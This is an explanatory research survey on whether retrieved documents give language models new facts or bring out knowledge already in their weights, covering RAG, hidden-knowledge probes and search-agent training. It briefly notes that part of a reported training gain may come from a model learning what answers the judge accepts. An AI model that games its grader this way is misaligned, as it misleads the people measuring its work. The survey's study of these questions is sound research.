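# Does Search Give Language Models Knowledge or Bring Out Reasoning They Already Have?

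## How retrieval works and what it might add

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question, a program puts them in a language model's prompt (the text the model reads before it responds), and the model writes an answer. Models get more factual questions right this way than they do alone, and many chatbots now search the web routinely.

A retrieved passage may help a model in three ways. It may contain a fact the model never learned, it may contain a fact the model learned but failed to produce, or it may trigger knowledge or reasoning the model already had, without containing the answer. Accuracy scores alone don't distinguish these cases, because in each one the model gets more answers right with search than without.

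The difference matters for dangers that depend on access to knowledge, such as help with making a weapon. If documents mostly provide missing facts, developers can lower the risk by keeping hazardous material out of training data and search results. If documents mostly bring out what a model already has, a safety test without search understates what the model can do. Estimates of uplift (how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have anyway) may also be too low.

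### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) distinguishes it from contextual knowledge, which reaches the model through its prompt, and notes that models often fail to use a prompt that contradicts their weights (a knowledge conflict). A model acquires parametric knowledge by learning to predict text, such as continuing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". This knowledge is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives these two limitations as the reasons for using retrieval.

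Researchers measure a model's parametric knowledge by asking it questions without giving it any accompanying text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) tested models this way and named the task "closed-book question answering". An open-book test also puts documents in the prompt. The gap between a model's closed-book and open-book scores is the usual measure of what retrieval adds.

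### The pipeline, step by step

Earlier systems had already combined a retriever with a language model. REALM, for example, did so during the model's initial training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, along with a general recipe that works as follows.

1. Split the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.
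2. Encode the passages. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that a passage and a question it answers tend to get similar lists. This happens once, before any question arrives, and the system keeps the vectors in an index.
3. Encode the question. A second network turns the question into a vector of the same length.
4. Rank the passages by inner product. The system multiplies the question's vector and a passage's vector entry by entry and adds up the results. With a question at (1, 2, 0), a passage at (2, 1, 0) scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and a passage at (0, 1, 3) scores 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, so the first ranks higher. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10.
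5. Generate. The program joins the retrieved text to the question, and the language model writes an answer.

In the 2020 system the last step involved some probability. Write x for the question, z for a passage and y for an answer. The inner products give each passage a retrieval probability p(z | x), and the generator gives the answer a probability p(y | x, z) for each passage in turn. The system then combines them:

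p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summing over the top k passages.

An answer therefore scores well if highly ranked passages make it likely. A simpler version, described in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), is now common. It ranks passages by inner product or by cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling all vectors to the same length), joins the top passages and the question into one long prompt, and runs the model on that prompt.

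The way passages are ranked strongly affects accuracy. Lewis and colleagues also tried BM25, an older formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, accuracy fell from 44.0% with the trained encoders to 31.8% with BM25, although both searched the same Wikipedia text. A low open-book score may therefore be the result of poor search.

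In a search agent, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of planning, querying, retrieving, integrating, verifying and stopping. The paper includes a system only if at least one decision about searching depends on what the model has worked out or found so far. This excludes ordinary RAG, where the program fixes the retrieval schedule in advance, and pipelines with several rounds if early results cannot change later searches.

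Asked where the architect of the Sydney Opera House studied, a one-shot retrieval system may return five passages about the building. An agent can read the name Jørn Utzon in one of them, search for his education, and find the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts. But if its model already stores Utzon's name, the agent can search for him straight away. An agent's parametric knowledge can therefore influence which documents it retrieves, which makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from that of the documents.

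### Supply, remind, elicit

A retrieved text *supplies* a fact when the model could not have produced that fact unaided. *LiveSearchBench* (2025), a benchmark that draws on recent changes to the public database Wikidata, includes a question about which country will host ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The answer is Brazil, but a model whose training ended before the organisers announced the location can only guess.

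A text *reminds* the model when it states a fact that the model has stored but failed to recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model said 2019 when it answered immediately, but 2018, the correct year, when the researchers filled its reasoning space with "Let me think." repeated many times. The filler contains no facts about Pennington, so the date presumably came from the weights, though the first answer was only one year off and the second could have been a lucky guess. A web page giving the date would have reminded the model of a fact it had already stored.

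To *elicit* is to bring out knowledge or reasoning that a model has but does not produce unaided. The text that elicits an answer need not contain it. The same model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. Gekhman and colleagues then gave it a list of related facts, including the earlier kings, from which they had removed the statement identifying the tenth. It answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king, so the content of the list made the difference. The facts came from the model's own earlier reasoning, but a retrieved page could have the same effect.

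In practice, it is hard to tell whether retrieval gives a model a new fact or helps it recall one it already stores. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) finds that leading models store many facts they fail to recall. A test that looks only at answers will count a fact as missing if the model never produces it in any attempt.

One document can also do two of these things at once, supplying a missing premise and letting the model use reasoning it already had. Suppose a small model has to find the period of a 2 kg mass bouncing on a spring of stiffness 200 newtons per metre, but does not know the formula T = 2π√(m/k). A retrieved textbook page gives the formula, but not the mass, the stiffness or the answer. The model still has to match the symbols to the numbers, divide 2 by 200, take the square root and multiply by 2π to get 0.63 seconds, and it could do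 all of these steps before it retrieved the page.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) did something close to this on real exams in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They extracted general facts from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, checked that the facts did not give away answers, and placed them before the questions given to weaker models. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 35.3% to 47.2%. Facts extracted from Qwen's own reasoning left it at 34.2%, so the extra text alone did not help. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from this result whether Qwen lacked DeepSeek's facts or had them and could not retrieve them. They also raise the possibility that a short list of relevant facts narrows the problem, even for a model that already knows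 them all.

### What each explanation predicts

Four tests help to separate the explanations. In the first and simplest, the model gives one direct answer without any retrieved documents (a closed-book test). The second is also closed-book, but researchers let the model think for longer, or sample many answers and count a question as solved if any of them is right. The estimated share of questions solved within k samples is called pass@k. In the third, researchers give the model documents that lack the answer. In the fourth, they give it oracle documents, which are known to contain the needed evidence, so that retrieval cannot fail.

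| Test | If documents supply | If documents remind | If documents elicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, one direct answer | Errors fall on facts that are rare in training or absent from it | Errors also fall on facts the model stores | Errors also fall on questions whose facts and steps the model has |
| Closed-book, more thinking or samples | Little gain beyond lucky guesses | Much of the gain from search appears without search | Much of the gain from search appears without search |
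| Documents that lack the answer | No gain, unless they contain a missing premise | No gain | Some gain from related material |
| Oracle documents | Large gain, even on facts absent from training | Large gain, but only on stored facts | Gain even where the text leaves steps to work out |

No single row is enough to decide between the explanations. They all predict that oracle documents help, so that test is informative only when the training data is known. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. They searched the text for the answers to standard question sets and split the questions by whether the search found the answer. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, one model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 11.4% of the questions whose answers were found in training without the relevant passage, and 67.2% with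 it. For questions whose answers were not found, it scored 1.5% without the passage and 55.4% with it.

The gains are 56 and 54 points. The second gain cannot come from reminding the model of facts it already knew, so for a model this size the passages mostly supplied facts it lacked. The first gain is harder to interpret, because a small model may see a fact in training without storing it. Adding a distractor (a passage on the right topic that does not help answer the question) lowered the Natural Questions score of another nanochat model of the same size from 19.8% to 15.2%.

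*LiveSearchBench* compared many closed-book samples with a single search-aided answer on six older question sets, and the closed-book samples often did as well or better. The comparison favors the closed-book side, which gets many tries and needs only one correct answer. Still, it shows that models could produce a good share of the answers from their weights alone.

Retrieval raised the score by a larger factor, but by fewer points, on facts newer than the training data. With RAG, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went from 20.9% to 52.8% on facts added to Wikidata in late 2021 (a factor of 2.5, or 32 points), and from 7.0% to 26.6% on facts from mid-2025 (a factor of 3.8, or 20 points). Thin coverage of new and obscure subjects in the search index may be part of the reason for the smaller point gain. Search therefore does not guarantee a large gain, even on questions that only a document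 can answer.

### One hundred questions

An invented example shows how the usual measure goes wrong. A model gets 50 of 100 questions right when it answers directly without documents. With extra thinking but still no documents, it gets those 50 and 20 more. With documents, it gets all 70 and another 20. It misses the last 10 under every condition.

| Condition | Right answers | Added |
|---|---|---|
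| Closed-book, direct answer | 50 | |
| Closed-book, extra thinking | 70 | 20 |
| With documents | 90 | 20 |

An evaluator who runs only the first and last conditions will measure a gain of 40 answers from search. The model could reach 20 of those without documents if given extra thinking, so for those 20 the documents only reminded it of facts it had already learned or prompted reasoning it could already do. The closed-book score with extra thinking is therefore a better baseline for measuring what the documents supplied, and it gives a gain of 20.

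Even 20 is only an estimate. It is too high if some of those facts were already in the weights and the model would have recalled them with more attempts, or if the documents elicited reasoning that extra thinking did not. It is too low if some of the 20 answers credited to extra thinking were lucky guesses. *IRB* (2026), a study of factual benchmarks, also found that every model it tested wrote less reasoning when it was given retrieved text. Adding documents can therefore reduce how much a model reasons, so a fair comparison has to track both the documents and the amount of reasoning.

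The example also assumes that documents never spoil an answer. In practice they do.

### What the early experiments found

The 2020 RAG paper already contained evidence for both sides. To show that retrieval can supply knowledge, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 positions of national leadership that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly when its index was the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders when its index was the 2018 Wikipedia. When the index was from one year and the question was about the other, accuracy was 12% or lower. The researchers had swapped the documents without changing the model's weights, so the documents determined the answers.

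Retrieval can also prompt a model to use knowledge it already has, as happened when the system wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway. It relied heavily on a retrieved passage to begin the title "The Sun Also Rises", and much less after the first word. When the researchers gave the opening "The Sun" to the same kind of generator without retrieval, it completed the title. They described retrieval's role as "drawing out specific knowledge stored in the parametric memory". The system also got 11.8% of Natural Questions items right when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Those answers could have come from the weights alone or from clues in the passages, and only a closed-book run on the same items could distinguish the two.

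*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested when retrieval helps. It introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on famous subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the most obscure subjects, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 19% correctly, and a far smaller model with retrieval did better. On famous subjects, retrieval added little and sometimes made answers worse.

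Their breakdown for GPT-3 is the real counterpart of the invented example:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong alone | 17% | 49% |

With retrieval, the score rose from 34% to 41%. Retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of the questions and did the reverse on 10%, so the 7-point gain understates how often it helped. The top passage contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions in the first group but only 14% in the second, which points to bad search results as the main cause of the losses.

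None of this shows how many of the rescued facts GPT-3 already stored. But Mallen and colleagues also tested GenRead, a method in which the model writes its own background document before answering. GPT-3 improved with GenRead even though it received no outside text. It still did badly on obscure subjects, as one would expect if eliciting knowledge works only when the model has already stored it. The best result on PopQA, 46.5%, came from a system that combined GenRead with retrieval and used the subject's popularity to decide when to retrieve.

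The PopQA findings have partly held up. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained PopQA facts directly into two small models and then added BM25 retrieval. The 4-billion-parameter model improved slightly, from 90% to 92%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse because wrong passages led it away from answers it had learned. Popularity is a less dependable guide than it was. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and two other models and found that the effect of popularity varied from model to model. The harm from search may now lie in questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally raises accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models less likely to decline those that have none.

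## Facts that models store but cannot recall

Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of their questions, but they could not tell how many of those facts the model had already stored, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether a fact is missing or just not recalled. If a model cannot name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, its weights may contain no link between Oasis and the Boardwalk, or they may contain a link that this question fails to bring out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues call missing facts "empty shelves" and stored facts that the model fails to recall "lost keys", and their experiment counts both.

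### Ten questions for every fact

The WikiProfile test set contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To build it, the researchers sampled 10,000 pages and had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro pick out details that do not change over time and are hard to guess. The same model wrote the questions and checked them against Google Search. The researchers dropped a fact if any question about it had more than one defensible answer.

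One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band. The ten questions about this fact fall into three categories.

- Two prompts test encoding (whether the weights store the fact). Both give the model the opening of the Wikipedia page, typically about 100 words, up to the point where Paterson's name would appear. One asks the model to continue the text and the other asks it for the bassist's name.
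- Four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in casual wording. The other two are reverse questions, which give the bassist and ask for the band.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the recall questions with answers to choose from.

Each model answered every question eight times, and a grading model marked the answers. Let g(q) be the share of correct answers to question q, leaving out any that the grader could not call right or wrong. Then, for a given fact:

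- the model *encodes* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding prompts;
- the model *knows* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

The researchers deliberately made the second standard stricter. One success in a training-like setting is enough to show that the weights store a fact, but a model that knows the fact should also answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed. They tested encoding without thinking (the text a model writes for itself before it answers), because a model might use thinking to work out a fact it does not store. They tested recall with and without thinking.

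The combinations give five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the 13 models. Gemma3 is a family of smaller Google models, and the versions shown have 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
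| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Large models store far more than they recall

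Gemini-3 and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts, though GPT-5.2 encodes only 92%. But Gemini-3-Pro encodes 26% of the facts without being able to recall them directly, and GPT-5 does the same for 34%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%, but its results section gives 26–34%, which matches the figures for individual models.) Thinking lets GPT-5 recall 64% of the facts it encodes but cannot recall directly (21.5 of 33.7 percentage points), and it lets the other models trained to think recall 40–65% of theirs.

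These figures allow a rough estimate of what search would add. Suppose a perfect search system found the right page for every fact that GPT-5 does not know without thinking, which is 38.5% of the set. The pages would help GPT-5 recall facts it already encodes (33.7% of the set) and supply facts it does not (4.8%). For Gemma3-1B, the pages would cover 99.2% of the set, of which the model encodes 13.5%. The same collection of pages would therefore mostly help the large model recall facts it already encodes, while giving the small model mostly new ones. This fits the nanochat results, where passages helped a small model about as much on facts missing from its training text as on facts that were in it.

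A larger model can store many more facts and still fail to recall a good number of them. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

The results also suggest that strong models have trouble with obscure subjects mainly because they fail to recall facts they have encoded. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The encoding gap is much wider in small models such as Gemma3-4B, so GPT-3's failures on obscure subjects in 2022 may well have come from missing facts.

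Models also do worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question runs in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, and 74% when it runs the other way. This disadvantage disappears when the questions are multiple-choice. Nine of the 13 models then did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Models can evidently recognize many answers that they fail to produce. Search results may help in the same way, since they also show a model candidate answers.

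The two definitions exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two tests, but must pass all four tests to count as knowing it. By these definitions, GPT-5 fails to recall about 35% of the facts it encodes. If users only asked questions in the direction of the original text, it would still fail to recall 17%.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

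None of these questions requires a chain of steps, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, which gives the model more chances to produce the right one. It might also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it recall the fact it has stored.

With thinking on, models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently across the eight attempts. Greater variety would have made them less consistent, so it does not explain their results. Variety does seem to explain much of the result for Gemma3, which reasons step by step only when prompted to. Its larger versions were more likely to be right at least once, but less likely to be right nearly every time. In the models trained to think, thinking also recovered 40–65% of facts that they encoded but did not directly know, and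 less than 20% of facts they did not encode, which supports the idea that thinking finds stored facts. The researchers acknowledge that inference is harder to rule out, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could have inferred it.

Gekhman and colleagues separated the effect of thinking for longer from the effect of what the thinking contains. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can run with thinking on or off, on two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult short factual questions. EntityQuestions uses fixed templates to ask, for example, who wrote a book or who married a given person.

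The first experiment replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." filler of the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% with no thinking to 26.2% with the filler, and on EntityQuestions from 45.7% to 55.4%. Ordinary thinking gives 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler provided most of the benefit on a single attempt.

The researchers also tested whether switching thinking on was enough to improve the model's answers. In the same mode but with the sentence written only once, the model did consistently worse than with the full-length filler, so length itself matters. A model performs a round of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes, so filler gives it more rounds before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and no amount of filler fully matched real thinking.

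The second experiment tested the content of the model's thinking. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had stated while thinking and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the correct answer or the answer the model had chosen. Then they gave the remaining facts back to the model as a list, with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with the list than with meaningless text of similar length. When they instead put the list where its thinking normally goes, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it had with its full thinking, using far less text.

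The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question. It left in other mentions of the answer, so some lists may still have contained the right name.

The question about the tenth king of Nepal suggests why this works. The model answered correctly once it had a list of the earlier kings, which let it continue a sequence instead of matching a number to a name. Its training text probably presented the kings in much the same way. Calderon and colleagues' encoding prompts have a similar effect, since they recreate the context in which the model likely saw the fact during training.

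False facts that a model generates while thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check every intermediate fact extracted from 100 samples of thinking per question. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%.

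Most of that difference probably arises because hard questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared samples of thinking about the same question and found a much smaller effect. They plotted each question's accuracy after false facts against its accuracy after true ones, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.86 for EntityQuestions and 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified, where a slope of 1 would mean no effect. This does not prove that the false facts caused the errors, since a sample that starts badly may go on to produce both. Still, keeping only samples whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions and from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified.

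### Answers that a thousand attempts do not produce

Some stored facts may not come out even with thinking and many attempts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for them by asking whether a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They give every candidate answer a score and calculate

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

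K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it would write the answer. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is right. If the probe produces a higher K than any score based on output, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

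One question in the study asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. There were two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a far higher probability than either correct answer, and its output probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly. In 1,000 attempts, the model sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

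Across 1,700 questions and three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to any set of samples that lacked it. A search result can also supply the missing answer, but this experiment doesn't show whether the model would choose it without a probe.

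The study is limited to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and picking an answer out of a list is easier than recalling it. But it suggests that even a closed-book test with many attempts (a high k in pass@k) can miss facts that a model stores. Such a test would then overstate how many facts search supplies.

Very little text may be enough to make a model recall a fact it stores. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Across 16 openly available models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Starting with a random token instead lowered accuracy.

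A first token is also a clue. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore also tried wrong first tokens, matched to the correct ones by type of answer and by the probability the model had assigned them. In four models, the continuation was more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. The models could thus distinguish some correct openings from wrong ones even when they would not have produced the correct ones themselves, but the margin is modest, and part of the improvement may come from the clue making the answer easier to guess. They suggest that retrieval could provide the right opening in practice, but they have not tested this.

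### Training a model to recall what it stores

If facts are already in the weights, training should be able to make them easier to recall without teaching them again. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tried this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered factual questions without reasoning first. Each model wrote several answers to each question, a judge model marked them right or wrong, and the training made the right ones more likely. The researchers then tested the models on other questions, excluding any about facts in the training questions.

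Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4%. Across three models and four question sets, the average relative gain was about 27%. Because the training questions did not cover the tested facts, most of the newly correct answers presumably came from knowledge already in the weights.

Repeated sampling supports this. On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. By 256 attempts, the difference had narrowed substantially. The untrained models could produce most of the same answers, but only rarely. Training was most likely to correct an error when the untrained model had occasionally produced the right answer. The trained model was right about 52% of the time when that answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, compared with 6–13% when it had never appeared.

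The most useful training examples were questions that the model had failed in all 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. During training, the model occasionally answered one of them correctly, and the reward then made that answer more common.

The method failed on SimpleQA, where the models' scores started at around 4–5% and hardly changed. A model that is almost never right gets almost no reward to learn from. Ma and Hewitt (2026) saw something similar in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, when they used reinforcement learning to improve a model's thinking about factual questions. Training on the quiz set TriviaQA raised performance by 9.9% on TriviaQA but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA.

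Some of the improvement that Yang and colleagues report may also come from the model learning what kind of answer the judge accepts. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since they also found gains when they trained on one question set and tested on another. The measured benefit of search therefore depends partly on how a developer has trained the model, because better recall would leave fewer facts for documents to supply, even if the model had stored nothing new.

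### What a retrieved page adds, and where the evidence stops

The strongest models already store most of the facts they miss on WikiProfile, so a page stating one of these facts would only help them recall it. The page is still useful because the user gets a correct answer. But blocking it would not remove the fact from the model, and longer thinking or a better prompt might still bring the fact out.

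Text without the answer can also bring out stored facts. WikiProfile's encoding prompts stop just before the answer, yet they get models to produce facts that a bare question does not. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, tested this with retrieved material. They gave Qwen2.5-7B short statements relevant to each question, after deleting any that contained the answer, and trained it to write the missing connecting facts. A second model, which they left unchanged, then answered using both the statements and the added facts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one fact, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 40.9%. On PopQA, which they had not used for training, it rose by less than one point, so the skill may not carry over well to single obscure facts.

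All this depends on what counts as storing a fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that a model may store the same fact separately for different kinds of question. They followed 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published intermediate versions. Each fact appeared in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. If the model kept a single copy of each fact, once it could produce the fact in one format, it should also be able to produce it in any other format it had mastered. In 48% of cases, it could not do so by the expected point.

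In related models, the researchers could also damage a fact in one format while largely sparing it in others by disabling small groups of components. A model may therefore complete a Wikipedia sentence about Bobby Paterson correctly but have no version of the fact that it can use to answer a question. WikiProfile would count this as a recall failure, although it is partly a storage failure. Thinking seems to help by drawing on the versions tied to other formats, because when Elhelo and colleagues disabled those versions, answers with thinking suffered more than direct answers.

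The encoding test may overstate how many facts models store. A 100-word passage narrows down the possible answers, and a capable model might guess some answers without having stored the facts. Gemma3-1B passed the test for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model cannot guess most answers from the passages, but a stronger model could make better use of the same clues. The 95–98% figure is probably best read as the share of facts that the leading models can produce under very favourable conditions.

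The choice of Wikipedia matters more because developers tend to favour it as training material and other websites repeat much of what it says, so a model's training data may contain the same fact many times. Even the least-viewed pages in the sample are public encyclopedia articles. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for other collections of text.

WikiProfile also leaves out facts that change over time, and it contains no private documents. If a fact was absent from a model's training data, such as the host of ICLR 2026, only a document can supply it. It is less clear whether models store specialist knowledge. The training data may include a result only once, in a technical paper, or include a summary that leaves out the crucial detail. The Wikipedia results do not show how often models store such facts. Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply, since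 Calderon and colleagues designed their method to work on other collections and estimated that profiling a leading model costs about $500.

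## Training a model to search without a search engine

Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models better at recalling facts. It can also teach a model to use a search engine. In 2025 researchers began to replace the search engine in this training, first with a second language model and then with the model being trained. A model that writes its own search results can draw only on its weights, so its score gives some idea of how much a real search engine supplies.

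### Learning from real results

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each attempt at a question runs as follows.

1. The model writes out its reasoning. If it lacks some piece of knowledge, it writes a query between two markers.
2. A program detects the closing marker, sends the query to a retriever that searches the 2018 Wikipedia, and pastes the top three passages into the text.
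3. The model continues writing with the passages in view, and may search again.
4. The attempt ends when the model gives an answer or uses up its allowance of steps.
5. The model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

The model is not shown examples of good queries, so it has to learn by trial and error which queries lead to right answers. The training update excludes the retrieved words because the model did not write them. When Jin and colleagues included those words, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

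That 43.1% is an average over seven question sets. The untrained model scored 18.1% when it answered directly and 30.4% with ordinary RAG. Jin and colleagues also trained the model on the same questions without search, and it reached 27.6%. Training alone therefore accounts for 9.5 of the 25 points between 18.1% and 43.1%, although the untrained score comes from a slightly different version of the model.

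The other 15.5 points needed documents, but some of those documents may only have helped the model recall facts already stored in its weights. In tests reported in *AdaSearch* (2025), the released 7-billion-parameter model searched on every question, including those it could answer without documents, so the agent's behaviour doesn't show how many documents did this.

### A second model writes the results

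Training a model with a real search engine can require hundreds of thousands of search requests, which are expensive, and the quality of the results is unpredictable. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) therefore used a second language model to simulate the search engine during training. For each query, this second model wrote five documents of about 30 words each.

The researchers first collected real search results and had a model judge whether each one answered its query. They used these examples to train the simulator to write either useful or noisy documents on request. The share of noisy documents then rises as training goes on. At step i of m, the probability of noise is

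p(i) = p_start + (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1) · (p_end − p_start),

with b set to 4. Halfway through training, the fraction equals (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), so the noise has risen only a third of the way to its final level. The model can learn the routine on good results before it has to cope with bad ones.

Sun and colleagues tested every model with real Google results. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 34.5% after training with a 14-billion-parameter simulator, 32.8% after training with Google, and 30.5% after training with a 3-billion-parameter simulator. The larger simulator's lead over Google is small, but a good simulator seems to train a model about as well as Google does.

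The simulator's prompt contained both the question and the correct answer, so its useful documents could state facts that neither the simulator nor the model being trained had stored. The trained models also had access to Google at test time. ZeroSearch shows that a model can learn how to search from invented documents, but it does not establish how many facts the weights hold.

### One model writes the queries and the results

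Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the outside source altogether in *SSRL* (Self-Search Reinforcement Learning). They used almost the same prompt as Search-R1, except that they also told the model to write the search results. The model writes its reasoning, queries, results and answer in one continuous text.

In one published example, a trained Llama-3.2-3B had to decide whether Dictyosperma and Huernia are both genera.

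1. The model restates the question.
2. It writes the query "Dictyosperma genus".
3. It writes a result describing Dictyosperma as a genus of plants in the asparagus family.
4. It writes the query "Huernia genus", followed by a result describing a genus of succulents in the family Apocynaceae.
5. It concludes that both are genera and answers yes.

The answer and the description of Huernia are right, but Dictyosperma is a palm, so the first result contains an invented detail. This error did not lower the reward, which depends only on the answer and the layout. A right answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one earns 0, and the correct layout adds 0.1 to either. A random guess would also have had a 50% chance of being right on this question.

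### What a thousand attempts can find

Before any training, Fan and colleagues measured how often models could reach the right answer by self-search if they had many attempts. They used pass@k. For each question the researchers draw K samples and count the number of correct ones, C. Then

pass@k = the average over all questions of 1 − (K − C choose k) / (K choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of different groups of k that one can pick from n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain no correct answer.

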